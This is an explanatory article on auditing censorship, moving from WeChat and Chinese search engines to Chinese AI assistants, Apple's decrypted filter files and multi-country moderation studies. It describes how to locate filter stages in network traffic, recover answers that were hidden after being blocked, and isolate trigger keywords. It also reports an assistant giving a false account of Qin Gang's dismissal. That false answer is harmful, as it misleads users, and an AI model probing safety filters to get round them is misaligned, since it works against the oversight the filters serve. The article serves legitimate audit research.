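WeChat, Tencent's chat app, had 806 million monthly users in 2016 and filtered messages on its servers. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) found that filtering applied only to accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, and that it continued even if the user moved abroad or later linked the account to a foreign number. Members of the same group chat could therefore be subject to different rules.

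Citizen Lab could not tell whether this was deliberate. Tencent may have wanted to keep mainland users under the filter wherever they went. Or it may have overlooked the problem, or bundled the filter with Chinese features, such as mobile payments, that users would want to keep when they travelled.

Earlier tests had given different results. In May 2013, an account with a US number could not send "Falun Gong" from a Chinese network but could send it from an American one, which suggested that WeChat used the network as its country signal. That December, an account with a Chinese number could not send the phrase from Canada, which suggested that the signal was the phone number. In early 2014 the researchers could not reproduce any blocking. Tencent may have changed the signal or used more than one. Either way, findings about which signal a product uses need to be dated, just like findings about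 which words it blocks.

WeChat also became less open about blocking. In 2013, it showed users a warning that mentioned local laws. By June 2016, blocked messages failed to arrive and neither the sender nor the recipient was notified, so they could discover the loss only by comparing their screens.

WeChat's filter did not apply to users with foreign numbers. However, according to the Open Technology Fund's *ICFP WeChat Privacy Report Part 1* (2023), earlier research had shown that WeChat monitored their communications for political content and used the results to build up the filter for Chinese accounts. Comparing which messages got through for each group would not have revealed this monitoring.

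### Testing a server-side filter with paired accounts

To test WeChat in 2016, Citizen Lab registered two accounts with mainland Chinese numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with a US number. The researchers sent messages from the Chinese accounts to a group chat and checked whether they appeared on the other accounts. They tested 26,821 keywords that earlier work had extracted from apps with client-side filters.

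In one-to-one chats, WeChat blocked only "Falun Gong", in simplified and traditional characters, and two months later it blocked nothing from the sample. In group chats it blocked 174 entries. It blocked 95 of these only when the exact phrase appeared. For example, it blocked "June 4 Memorial" but allowed the same words when the researchers spread them over a sentence. The other 79 were combinations, which it blocked when all their parts appeared anywhere in a message.

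Keyword combinations are easy to misread because a long blocked message contains many words that could be responsible. An auditor can find the smallest triggering combination by shortening the message while WeChat still blocks it, until removing anything more would let it through. The search could start with one blocked message of three short sentences, which said that the sender's birthday was June 4, that the sender was a student, and that the sender was reading a book on democracy movements.

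| Text sent by the Chinese account | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole message | Blocked | It contains at least one trigger |
| The first two sentences | Delivered | The last sentence contains a necessary part |
| "democracy movement" | Delivered | That part is not enough alone |
| "student" + "democracy movement" | Delivered | Something in the first sentence is also necessary |
| "June 4" + "democracy movement" | Delivered | "student" is necessary |
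| "June 4" + "student" + "democracy movement" | Blocked | This is the smallest triggering combination |

Citizen Lab reported that WeChat blocked the full message and the three keywords together but delivered each keyword alone. The other results in the table follow from that rule.

A program can isolate the keywords much faster by repeatedly cutting the text in half. If WeChat still blocks the first half of a message, the second half isn't needed to trigger the block. If not, the program restores part of what it removed and tries again. Each test halves the range in which a keyword can end, so finding the end in a 64-character message takes about six tests. The program then finds where the keyword begins and checks whether that keyword alone triggers the block. If it doesn't, the program searches the earlier text for the next keyword.

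The same method showed how specific WeChat's rules could be during the "709" crackdown on Chinese human rights lawyers, which began on 9 July 2015. Techdirt's *China's Precision Censorship Machine Allows Some Controversial Keywords* (2017) reported that WeChat allowed "Mainland China", "Wang Quanzhang's Wife" and "Harassment on Relatives" separately but blocked messages that combined all three. Wang was one of the detained lawyers. Citizen Lab also found 58 blocked images about the crackdown. Accounts with foreign phone numbers could send both the words and the images.

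Sample testing finds only what researchers think to try, so 174 is a minimum. It can also miss short-lived rules. In August 2016, WeChat blocked a four-part keyword combination about a strike in Lianyungang, where residents were protesting against a rumoured nuclear plant, but it had stopped doing so by November. Reusing extracted lists makes the choice of words less arbitrary, and repeating the tests catches some changes. Citizen Lab did both in 2013, when it ran all 4,256 chat keywords through Sina Weibo's search four times between June and August.

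Citizen Lab used a better design to test web links than it used for messages. It tested a million popular websites in WeChat's built-in browser with a Chinese account on a Chinese network, a Chinese account on an American network and a Canadian account on an American network. Some sites were blocked on one attempt and available on the next, so the researchers retested every disagreement and discarded those that did not recur. WeChat blocked 41 sites for the Chinese account on both networks but not for the Canadian account, so the account must have caused the difference. However, the test did not include a foreign account on a Chinese network, the combination in which WeChat had blocked "Falun Gong" in May 2013 for an account with a US number.

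### Comparing search services in China

Search engines present a problem that chat apps do not, because an empty results page may mean either that the company blocked the search or that no results exist. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), a comparison of eight search services available in China, solved this with searches that should always return something, which it called truisms. On Bing, the researchers searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the word they were testing. Since pages about Microsoft exist, an empty result meant that the other word had triggered a filter.

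These tests work because the filter and the search engine process the same text differently. On Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer site, the researchers searched for posts that contained "the" but not Xi Jinping's name. The search engine treated his name as a term to exclude, but the filter only scanned the text for his name, so it blocked the search.

A variation of the test detected a less obvious kind of censorship, in which a search engine shows results only from approved sources such as state media. The researchers searched for a word only on microsoft.com, which was unlikely to be an approved site. If the search returned no results, the engine was hiding unapproved sources for that word. Citizen Lab calls this soft censorship, and uses "hard censorship" for cases where the engine shows no results from any source.

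The researchers first tested 18,863 names of well-known people from Wikipedia in October 2022 and found that 1,054 were censored by at least one service. In February 2023 they ran 505,903 keywords from older censorship lists through seven of the services and found 60,774 keyword combinations that triggered censorship. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, blocked their automated searches before the test was complete. They also tested news articles continuously from January 2023 and soon found new censorship rules about recent events, such as one on Weibo for "Chinese spy balloon".

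Finding the exact trigger often changed the interpretation. Weibo censored the word "potato" because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana. A journalist had noticed the censorship after President Xi's public argument with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, whose Chinese nickname is "little potato". Bing restricted results for the actress Xi Xue only because she shares the president's surname.

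Baidu, China's leading search engine, had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi's surname, many of them for misspellings and insults, while Bing had one rule that covered every search containing the character. Counting rules would make Baidu look far stricter on Xi, although Bing's rule affected more searches.

Citizen Lab estimated the reach of each censorship rule by using Bing's Canadian version to count the web pages that contained all the rule's keywords. By this measure, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall but more on politics and religion, while Baidu was stricter on sex, drugs and other crime. According to Fox News, Microsoft said it had not yet been able to analyse the findings fully.

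The ranking should be read with some caution. It uses web pages as a rough substitute for people's searches, and a rule could cover millions of pages that nobody in China looks for. The researchers also tested Bing through a connection in China but tested the Chinese services from Toronto, so the comparison would be distorted if Baidu treated foreign visitors differently. The surname rule, which does not depend on the scoring, is enough to refute the idea that an American company will necessarily censor less.

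Chiu (2024), in *Microsoft Bing’s censorship in China is even “more extreme” than Chinese companies’*, published by Rest of World, described a newer Citizen Lab study of Bing's translation service. According to Chiu, Bing blocked the whole translation whenever the text mentioned Xi, and it censored translations more than Baidu and Tencent did.

In 2022, Citizen Lab found that Bing's autocomplete suggestions left out politically sensitive Chinese names in the United States and Canada as well as in China, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians*. An audit that used North America as its uncensored baseline would have underestimated the effect of Chinese rules on those suggestions.

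### Applying these methods to AI assistants

Auditors can also use paired accounts to test AI assistants. An auditor can register one account with a Chinese phone number and another with a Canadian one, put both on the same network and ask the same questions. The WeChat link test shows why it is worth repeating this on a second network, to cover all four combinations of account and network. Regular tracking is also useful, and matters at least as much, because companies replace whole models as well as word lists.

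An auditor can adapt overlap measures by comparing the sets of test questions that two assistants refuse, instead of two word lists. If one refuses 30 questions, the other refuses 20 and they have ten in common, the Jaccard similarity is 10/40, or 0.25. Unlike an extracted word list, this score depends on the researcher's choice of questions. A low score would still suggest that two companies under the same law had made different decisions.

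Truisms may help auditors tell a restriction from missing knowledge. Citizen Lab cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who asked ChatGPT what religion the first Jewish president of the United States will be. ChatGPT replied that it was impossible to predict. Missing knowledge could not explain this reply, because the answer was in the question. An auditor could write similar questions about politically sensitive people and events.

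AI assistants usually have no complete keyword list for researchers to recover. Researchers may still be able to extract a list if a company puts its filter on the device, as code in Apple's test software suggests Apple will do in China, and the halving search should work on any plain keyword filter in a Chinese AI service. But a model that has learned during training to avoid a subject does not contain a file of forbidden words, so even researchers who download an open-weight model in full have to ask it questions to find out what it avoids.

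The search for a smallest combination can return nonsense when a filter does not use keywords. In an early example, Bing's filter for sexual content was probably a machine-learning classifier, which judges a text as a whole. The search returned four combinations, most of which made no sense. One was the word "you" three times followed by an obscenity.

Search services were sometimes inconsistent, perhaps because their servers had slightly different lists, and Citizen Lab dealt with this by repeating each search for a trigger twice, an hour apart. An assistant's answers vary much more from one attempt to the next, because randomness is a normal part of how it writes. Suppose it refuses a question 70 percent of the time when a sensitive phrase is present, and the halving search takes six steps with the phrase still in the text. The chance that it refuses all six times is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent.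 In the other 88 percent of searches, at least one answer would lead the auditor to discard the wrong half of the text. The auditor therefore has to ask each shortened version many times and compare refusal rates. Even then, cutting a sentence may change the rate because it changes what the question means.

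## Inspecting the software and network traffic of AI assistants

Two assistants can refuse the same share of questions in different ways. One may block a question on arrival, while the other writes an answer and then deletes it. An auditor can often tell which happened by recording everything the company's server sends to the browser, including what the browser does not display. If the filter runs on the user's device, the auditor can try to read the filter's files, as researchers did with older chat apps.

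Ablove and colleagues recorded the traffic of five Chinese assistants: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. They were looking for blocking by software separate from the models and treated the models' own refusals as a side issue.

### Locating a block in the traffic

The browser and the server encrypt their messages so that nobody in between can read them. But the browser has to decrypt the messages to display them, so researchers who control the browser can record them in readable form. The researchers don't need access to the company's computers, and they don't see anyone else's chats.

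Ablove and colleagues recorded the traffic while a program used each assistant's web page as a person would. The program opened a new chat for every question so that earlier questions could not affect the answer. It typed each question one character at a time and saved the text that appeared on the page. The researchers therefore had a record of both what the server sent and what a user would have seen in each attempt.

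The server's messages arrive in a fixed order. If the assistant searches the web, the search terms and results come first. The answer follows in pieces of a few words each, and a final message marks the end. The point where this sequence breaks off shows where the block happened:

- If neither a search nor an answer begins, the block happened at input.
- If a search begins but no part of an answer arrives, it happened at the search stage.
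- If pieces of an answer arrive before an error message replaces them, it happened at output.

The researchers' slides show what happened after a user asked, "Tell me about mass surveillance in China". The server first sent a list of web pages, including one from Wikipedia and one from Human Rights Watch. It then sent several sentences about state monitoring, the Xinjiang region and street cameras. The error code "data_inspection_failed" followed, and the user was left with a warning about inappropriate content. The traffic shows that the question had passed the input filter and that the model had written most of an answer, which a screenshot of the warning would not show.

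Each company marks its blocks differently. DeepSeek's server normally ended an answer with "stop", but ended a blocked one with "content_filter". Qwen's error message named the stage of the block, "input" or "output". Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such codes, so the researchers had to combine several clues. Doubao's pop-up suggesting a change of subject arrived over a separate connection, and they used the conversation's identification number to match it to a question. When Baidu-Chat's page displayed only a word or two of a complete answer, they ruled out a slow browser by checking that the same questions repeatedly had this result. These inferences are reasonable but less certain than those based on an error code.

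Some signals can be mistaken for blocks. Qwen sometimes displayed a warning about sensitive content but left the answer on the screen. In those cases, the error in the traffic came from a separate request for suggested follow-up questions.

The traffic also contained labels that users never saw. Doubao gave each exchange a risk number from 0 to 13, and every blocked exchange had the number 1, 5, 6 or 13. Qwen attached subject tags such as "Politics" and "Core Socialist Values" to questions it had not blocked. Auditors could use such labels to look for soft restrictions, for instance by checking whether answers with a particular label are shorter or vaguer than the rest.

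American companies' APIs label some blocks too, and auditors can read these labels without decrypting anything. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that work inside companies, describes how APIs responded when a provider's filter stopped a request before the model answered. Anthropic's API gave "refusal" as the reason and returned no text, OpenAI's returned an error about a possible cybersecurity risk, and Gemini's returned a notice that its filters had blocked the request. These blocks occurred in only 10 of 13,500 runs and were unrelated to any country. Still, an auditor who saves only the text of each reply would record Anthropic's block as a blank answer and might mistake it for a technical fault.

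### Blocks by stage in March 2025

Ablove and colleagues worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to choose 80 questions that might trigger censorship. They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each assistant all 240 versions five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. Each assistant therefore received 1,200 questions, all with web search available. The models included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-1.0 and Qwen-2.5-Max.

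| Assistant | Versions blocked at least once, of 240 | Blocks, of 1,200 attempts | Share at input | Share at search | Share at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 504 | 0.2% | 21.2% | 78.6% |
| Kimi | 117 | 384 | 15.6% | 31.5% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 230 | about 36% | under 4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen | 62 | about 223 | 74% | none | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | at most 70 | 88.7% | none | 11.3% |

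All five companies operated under the same Chinese rules, but Baidu-Chat blocked questions at least seven times as often as Doubao. Qwen and Doubao stopped most of the questions they blocked before the model processed them, whereas Baidu-Chat nearly always started a search first and often wrote a full answer before hiding it. These differences between companies resemble the earlier finding that chat and streaming companies wrote their own keyword lists.

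The table leaves out refusals that the model wrote itself and answers that gave only the official account, so Doubao's low figure does not show that it is the most open of the five. A low count could even mean that more of the restriction is inside the model, because a company that trains its model more thoroughly needs fewer blocks.

Every assistant blocked fewer questions in English than in simplified Chinese, although for most the gap was small. Qwen had the largest gap, blocking 16 questions in English and 24 in simplified Chinese. But its input filter was sometimes stricter in English. The filter blocked two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, while Qwen usually answered the same two in Chinese. This result would be unlikely if a company had simply translated one list of rules.

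### Hidden answers and search results

When one of these assistants blocked an answer at the output stage, much of the answer had already reached the user's computer. Baidu-Chat had sent the whole answer. DeepSeek's and Qwen's interrupted answers were on average almost as long as their complete ones, while Kimi's were noticeably shorter.

These hidden answers help an auditor find the source of a restriction. If the hidden answer is a frank account of the Tiananmen killings, the restriction comes from the output filter. If it is evasive, the model or its instructions also restrict the subject.

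Kimi's server sent an average of 27 search result links per question and Baidu-Chat's about 24, even when the response was then blocked. The ten websites that each assistant returned most often came to 33 different sites in all. The assistants could draw on seven sites that are inaccessible to users in mainland China, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

It is unclear whether those foreign pages caused the blocks. DeepSeek answered 22 percent of questions after completing a search and 88 percent when it skipped the search. However, it rarely searched, and it may have done so mainly for questions that were more likely to be blocked anyway. Qwen answered slightly more often after a search. The timing of the blocks also counts against a simple ban on foreign sites. DeepSeek found Wikipedia pages in 33 attempts and blocked 28 of those attempts. A filter that rejected Wikipedia links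 should have acted as soon as the links arrived, but 27 of the 28 blocks came after the answer had begun.

None of this rules out a search filter that runs on the company's server. If the company removes pages from the results before sending them, the traffic contains only the remaining pages. An auditor would have to compare those with another search engine's results, and even then the difference might come from ordinary ranking. Baidu-Chat, for instance, returned links to Baidu's own sites 45 percent of the time, which could simply be commercial self-interest.

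### Keyword combinations in the input filters

To find out what triggered the input filters, Ablove and colleagues broke each blocked question into its sensitive parts. Software picked out names of people, places and organisations, and the experts chose terms for the 27 percent of questions where it found none. The researchers then submitted every combination of these terms and noted which ones the assistant blocked.

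Every question that an assistant blocked at input contained at least one combination that triggered the filter by itself. So did every question that Baidu-Chat blocked after choosing its search terms but before sending any results. Baidu-Chat reused the user's question as its search term, so this block probably worked like an input filter that ran slightly later.

One would expect this from a keyword-combination filter like WeChat's, but it is not proof, because a machine-learning classifier might also flag a short phrase made entirely of sensitive words. A stronger test would put each combination into many unrelated sentences. A keyword filter would block all of them, while a classifier would probably let some of the harmless ones through.

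The input and output filters seem to share some rules. The researchers collected terms that were likely to appear in blocked answers and found that some also triggered the input filter when a user typed them. One such term on Kimi was "Great Firewall", the common name for China's system for blocking foreign websites.

### Consistency over five repetitions

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input, it blocked that question in all five attempts. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese, along with "What does 'May 35th' mean?" People use "May 35th" to refer to 4 June, the date of the killings, while avoiding censorship.

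Output blocking was much less regular. Of 349 queries that an assistant blocked at output at least once, only 29 (8 percent) were blocked at output in all five attempts. This is probably because an input filter checks the same text every time, while an output filter checks a newly generated answer. DeepSeek reliably blocked "Who is the leader of China?" at output because almost any correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. A question about censorship in general might produce a forbidden phrase in one answer but not the next. The filter itself may also be somewhat inconsistent, but this is hard to check because a model seldom writes exactly the same answer twice.

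The number of attempts an auditor needs in sample testing therefore depends on whether the block is on the input or the output. One attempt would have been enough to find nearly all the input blocks. With output blocks, making only one attempt per country can show a difference between countries that doesn't exist. Suppose an output filter blocks a question half the time everywhere. If an auditor asks it once from Shanghai and once from Sydney, there is a 50 percent chance (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) that exactly one attempt will be blocked.

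Asking each question five times helps but can still give a misleading result. If the true blocking rate is 20 percent, the chance of seeing no block in five attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one block needs 14 attempts. Likewise, a question with a true blocking rate of 80 percent has a 33 percent chance of being blocked all five times, so some of the 29 questions that were blocked on every attempt might have received an answer on a sixth.

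Recording the traffic reduces some of this uncertainty because it captures the text that came just before each block, while the screen shows only which answers succeeded or failed. If 20 interrupted answers to different questions all stop shortly after the same name, that name is a good candidate for the trigger. The auditor can then check whether it also appears in answers that got through.

### The tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan

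The researchers ran their main tests from the United States. Before that, on 19–24 February 2025, they tried all five assistants over public wifi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan to see whether the blocking depended on location.

The tests showed no difference between the three places. In each place, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at input as they did in the other two, and Baidu-Chat blocked 14 questions before the search stage. The server's message format was also the same, and Kimi and Baidu-Chat used the same server address in all three places.

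This null result is strong evidence that the companies did not apply their input filters only to networks in mainland China. If they had, the Tiananmen question would have got through in Taipei and Singapore. Chance is also unlikely to have hidden a difference between the three places, because input blocks hardly vary between attempts. People who used these products in countries with no such censorship law were therefore still subject to Chinese restrictions.

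These tests don't show whether users in China saw the same blocks, because none used a mainland network. The companies may have applied stricter rules in China than abroad. The comparison is also much weaker for output blocking, because the researchers reported no separate results by location. Without many more attempts, a modest difference between Singapore and Seoul would be hard to distinguish from variation between repeats of the same test.

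The tests changed the network, but the paper does not mention changing the account. An assistant that relied on the account's phone number, as WeChat did in 2016, would therefore have shown no difference in the February test.

The law in the developer's home country is the most plausible cause of the blocks that remained the same abroad. Language alone cannot explain them, because the assistants also blocked questions in English. But the questions were mostly about subjects that are sensitive in China, so the results do not show whether these companies also protect other governments from criticism.

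At least one of the companies had the information needed to treat countries differently. Doubao's web page kept open a connection that carried the user's country and network address to a server in China. An auditor can use such traffic to list the country signals a company receives, then vary them one at a time. The traffic does not show what the company does with them.

### Apple's decrypted filter files

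When both the model and its filter run on the user's device, the text may never leave the device, so recording network traffic is of little use and the filter's files are a better source. Apple Intelligence runs partly on the device, and the technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists content filtering and locale-specific evaluation among Apple's safeguards. Apple encrypts the filter rules, but in mid-2025 a developer decrypted a set of them and published it on GitHub.

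The rules were in separate files for different features, such as suggested email replies, and some features had separate files for different languages. Each file could contain exact phrases and patterns that match several spellings. A "reject" rule stops a request or an answer that contains the phrase. A "replace" rule swaps the phrase for another one and lets the rest of the text through. An auditor who can only test the product from outside will notice rejections far more easily, because they usually produce a hard refusal. A replacement changes the wording without telling the user, so it can act as a soft restriction.

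Evidence on regional differences is thin. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one reader compared the American and Danish lists for suggested email replies. The Danish list banned Danish translations of phrases on the American list, such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant". The reader had expected the Danish list to reflect prejudices more common in Denmark, and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in the American media.

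If that comparison is right, Apple had translated one policy into another language, and the Danish file would be language-specific but not a country-specific restriction. But the comparison comes from one anonymous reader, involves two lists for a single feature, and doesn't cover the other files.

Apple has written different rules for different places before. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) tested Apple's filter for messages that customers asked to have engraved on its products. It found 1,045 filtered keywords for mainland China, more than for any of the other five regions it tested.

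Apple also still supplies some AI safety software as separate components that researchers can find on a device. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) lists the extra disk images that macOS 26.2 loads on Macs with Apple Intelligence. One image, for code generation, has the words "safety guardrail" and "generic" in its name. "Generic" may mean that the image is the same in every country, but a file name is weak evidence.

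A better approach is to compare the files themselves. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) extracted more than a thousand machine-learning files from Apple's operating systems and devices. They found that Apple's text message filter uses different models for Indian English and American English. The filter sorts messages into categories such as promotions and has nothing to do with what Siri may say, but the difference shows that a user's locale can determine which model a phone runs.

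The same researchers used digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to check whether files from different Apple products were identical. Once Apple Intelligence is publicly available in mainland China, an auditor could use this method to compare the filter files on an iPhone bought in Shanghai and one bought in Sydney. Matching fingerprints would show that the files are the same. If the fingerprints differed, the auditor would still have to decrypt the files to learn whether the difference concerned politics or something ordinary, such as spelling.

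The files published in 2025 cannot replace that test because they are more than a year older than the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence, which developers first received in November 2026. They also do not include the "security mechanism" from a local company that appeared in Apple's test software in August.

### Restrictions that leave no trace

Companies could prevent most of the leaks that make traffic analysis possible by having the server check the whole answer before sending any of it. The user would wait longer, but a blocked answer would never reach the browser. Ablove and colleagues warn in their slides that the leaks may not last. The services were already changing while they worked; Baidu-Chat, for example, began to offer DeepSeek's models, so a test of Baidu's product could now involve another company's model. Moonshot AI has since released Kimi K3, and the 2025 figures for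 Kimi-1.0 should not be applied to it.

A trained restriction is harder to detect, because the server sends a trained refusal like any other answer. Ablove and colleagues found 57 short refusals with no sign of a filter, 36 of them from DeepSeek. One question that led to such a refusal was about the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialisation campaign, which ended in a famine. The refusals used a few fixed sentences, but no question led to a refusal every time. On average, a question that led to a refusal did so in three of five attempts.

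The researchers attribute these refusals to training, which is plausible, but a hidden instruction in the system prompt could also cause them, and the traffic would look identical. An auditor could test for such an instruction by downloading the open-weight version of the model, where one exists, and running it without the company's instructions.

Training can also change an answer without causing a refusal. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) point out in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that a model trained on censored text may be less likely to express the views that censors removed. The change happens during training, before anyone asks a question, so there is no blocked message to find.

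When the researchers asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former Chinese foreign minister, had been dismissed, four of its five answers cited reports about his private life. The other said that he had not been dismissed and that his departure was a normal rotation of officials. The server delivered all five as ordinary answers, and nothing in the traffic marked the false one.

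## Asking the same questions from different countries

When a restriction leaves no trace in the traffic, an auditor can ask the same question from several countries and compare the answers. The cheapest way is to use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country so that the assistant's server sees that computer's network address instead of the user's. In 2025, Lipphardt and colleagues tested models through VPN connections in 12 countries. Their study of over 700,000 answers is the main evidence on whether location changes what models will say. Its results on location are weaker than they look, mainly because the researchers could not reach the same models from every country.

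### The design of the 12-country test

The researchers chose countries whose internet freedom scores ranged from China and Iran at the bottom to the United States and Germany at the top. They then gathered 1,118 statements that they expected models to refuse or handle cautiously. Most came from news outlets, reports and conversations with people from those countries. About half (550) dealt with politics. The rest covered religion (228), sexuality (120), hate speech (114) and a mixed category (106) that included questions about building bombs.

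Many of the entries were provocations rather than requests for information. One complained that China had deteriorated since Liu He became vice premier, and another asked where in Cuba to find the best prostitutes. The researchers wrote everything in English, translated it by machine and had 12 native speakers check the translations. This made 13 languages, including two forms of Chinese.

Sending every statement in every language from every country would have cost about ten times as much, so the researchers used at most 20 statements for each combination of country and category, such as German politics or Egyptian religion. They picked ten by hand and drew the other ten at random. Before each statement, they added a short instruction telling the model that it was "an expert at responding to statements".

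The study covered 15 models. The researchers queried eight through their companies' APIs, using a VPN connection in each country, and ran eight on their own servers. DeepSeek V3 was in both groups.

The researchers used other models to classify the answers. Three general-purpose models decided by majority vote whether each answer was hard moderation, the researchers' term for a complete refusal. For soft moderation, two general-purpose models voted with a classifier that the researchers had trained. The moderation rate below is the share of answers classified as hard or soft moderation.

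### What changed with location

The moderation rate from Russia was 33.0 percent, compared with an average of 29.8 percent across all locations. Russia's rate was statistically significantly different from that of every other country except Cuba and Iran.

Individual models showed much larger gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50 percent of its answers about German politics when the researchers asked from India, compared with about 35 percent when they asked from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil.

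The paper's abstract mentions relative differences of up to 60 percent across locations. But the example it gives, soft moderation in 14.3 percent of German "contexts" and 24.9 percent of Zulu ones, compares languages. The results section has the same two figures for prompts in German and Zulu, averaged over all locations. In their conference slides, Lipphardt and colleagues are more modest. They say that location had a small impact, language a large one, and the choice of model and subject the largest. The overall rates fit that order:

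| What varied | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 29.8% (average of all locations) | 33.0% (Russia) | 3.2 |
| Language | 22.4% (Portuguese) | 33.8% (Zulu) | 11.4 |
| Model | 20.6% (GPT-4.1) | 38.4% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 17.8 |
| Subject | 13.3% (religion) | 70.0% (mixed category) | 56.7 |

The first row understates the full range because it compares Russia with the average rather than with the lowest country. Still, the 3.2-point difference is small enough that a flaw in the comparison could produce all of it.

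### Different models in different countries

Several companies refuse to serve some of the 12 countries at all, so the averages for those countries come from fewer models:

| Vantage points | Models that answered through an API |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, United States | All eight: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini Flash (2.0 and 2.5), GPT-4.1, its mini version, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 |
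| China | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Russia | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 |
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek V3 |

The three models tested from Russia included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate in the study (38.37 percent), but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.62 percent). This selection of models raises the Russian average even if no model behaves differently there.

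A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that every model behaves identically in every country, and that the six models other than Claude and GPT-4.1 each have a rate of 29.8 percent. Then the averages would be:

All eight models: (38.37 + 20.62 + 6 × 29.8) / 8 = 29.7 percent

Russia's three models: (38.37 + 2 × 29.8) / 3 = 32.7 percent

That is almost exactly the reported gap, even though the calculation assumes location has no effect. The real rates of the other six models will differ from 29.8 percent, and if Grok 2's rate is well below that, availability explains less of the gap. So the calculation doesn't prove that availability caused the Russian result, but it shows that the result isn't evidence that models are more restrictive towards people in Russia.

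The pattern by subject also makes Russian law an unlikely cause. When queried from Russia, the models moderated political statements 15 percent less than average, in relative terms, although one would expect the Russian government to want such statements restricted.

China's most striking figure has the same problem. Moderation of hate speech was 54.5 percent above average from the Chinese vantage point, but only DeepSeek and two Gemini models answered there. The results for Germany and Brazil are harder to dismiss because all eight models answered in both countries. Moderation of political statements was 38.3 percent above average in Germany and 34.1 percent in Brazil. These are relative differences, so if the baseline is the study's 17.1 percent average for politics, the gaps are about six or seven percentage points.

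### Random statements and single attempts

The choice of statements could still explain part of the German and Brazilian figures. The paper calls the ten hand-picked statements in each group "shared" and the ten random ones "variable", and describes a procedure that used every statement equally often. That would require drawing new random statements during the test, so the models probably received partly different statements in different countries.

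There were 56 statements on German politics. Every model got the same ten from every location, plus ten chosen at random from the remaining 46. If Gemini treated the shared ten identically in India and Brazil, its moderation rates on the random ten would have to differ by about 42 points to produce the overall 21-point gap, which is a lot for two random sets of ten.

But the researchers had not chosen this comparison in advance. With 44 combinations of country and category and eight models with APIs, there were more than 350 cases, each with up to 12 locations to compare. The paper presents this one because it stood out, and among so many cases, some will have large gaps by chance.

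The reported significance test does not settle the matter because, as the paper describes it, the test treats the 260 answers per location (20 statements in 13 languages) as independent. A statement that is provocative in German is usually provocative in Turkish too, so the effective sample is closer to 20 than to 260.

German political statements met the most resistance in India, which has no obvious reason to restrict them. If a local law had caused the gap, we would expect the most resistance in Germany.

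The researchers asked each question only once per model, language and location, which they list as a limitation. This matters little for the overall averages. DeepSeek alone gave 75,364 answers through its API, or about 6,280 per location. If the other models gave similar numbers, the Russian rate is based on some 19,000 answers, and random variation in individual answers would move it by well under one point. But one attempt is not enough for a single statement or a group of 20. The study also didn't measure how much answers vary when the same question is repeated under the same conditions.

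Model updates may have added some variation. Data collection took about three months, and the researchers requested Claude and Grok under names ending in "latest", which can switch to a new version. If they tested countries one after another, an update during the test could look like an effect of location.

### What a change of network address can affect

A language model receives text, not the user's network address, so a user's location can change an answer only if the company's software passes the location to the model, chooses a different model or applies a different filter. When Lipphardt and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 on their own servers and put a location in the prompt, the model's moderation rate did not change significantly.

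Newer evidence suggests that some APIs ignore the network address. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent 300 questions on consumer topics to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs in October 2026, with web search on. They used their own connection in Canada and VPN connections in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked each question twice from each place, which gave them the baseline that the 12-country study lacks.

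They measured which websites the answers cited. First they calculated the overlap between two identical requests from one place, using the Jaccard similarity that earlier researchers had used for keyword lists. Then they subtracted the overlap between requests from different places:

effect of location = overlap within one place − overlap between places

If identical requests have an overlap of 0.5 and requests from two countries have an overlap of 0.1, the effect of location is 0.4. The effect is close to zero if location makes no difference.

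For ChatGPT, the effect of moving to another country was at most 0.01. For Gemini, it was about 0.4 for questions with a local answer, such as the best plumber nearby, and still 0.23 for questions like "best robot vacuum", where location should hardly matter. Gemini showed zero effect between New York and Los Angeles, so its search seems to use only the country.

ChatGPT did respond to location when the researchers declared one in a separate API setting. Doing the same had no effect on Gemini. An auditor who switches a VPN from Berlin to Delhi may therefore not be changing anything that ChatGPT's API uses, so getting the same answers from both cities would not be evidence that OpenAI has no country-specific rules.

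Chen and Koudas tested small models and did not study refusals or political questions. Their Gemini result also cannot explain the gap between India and Brazil, because Lipphardt and colleagues kept the APIs' default settings and do not report using web search. The Gemini result does confirm that search results can vary by country, which can change an answer even when no rule restricts its content.

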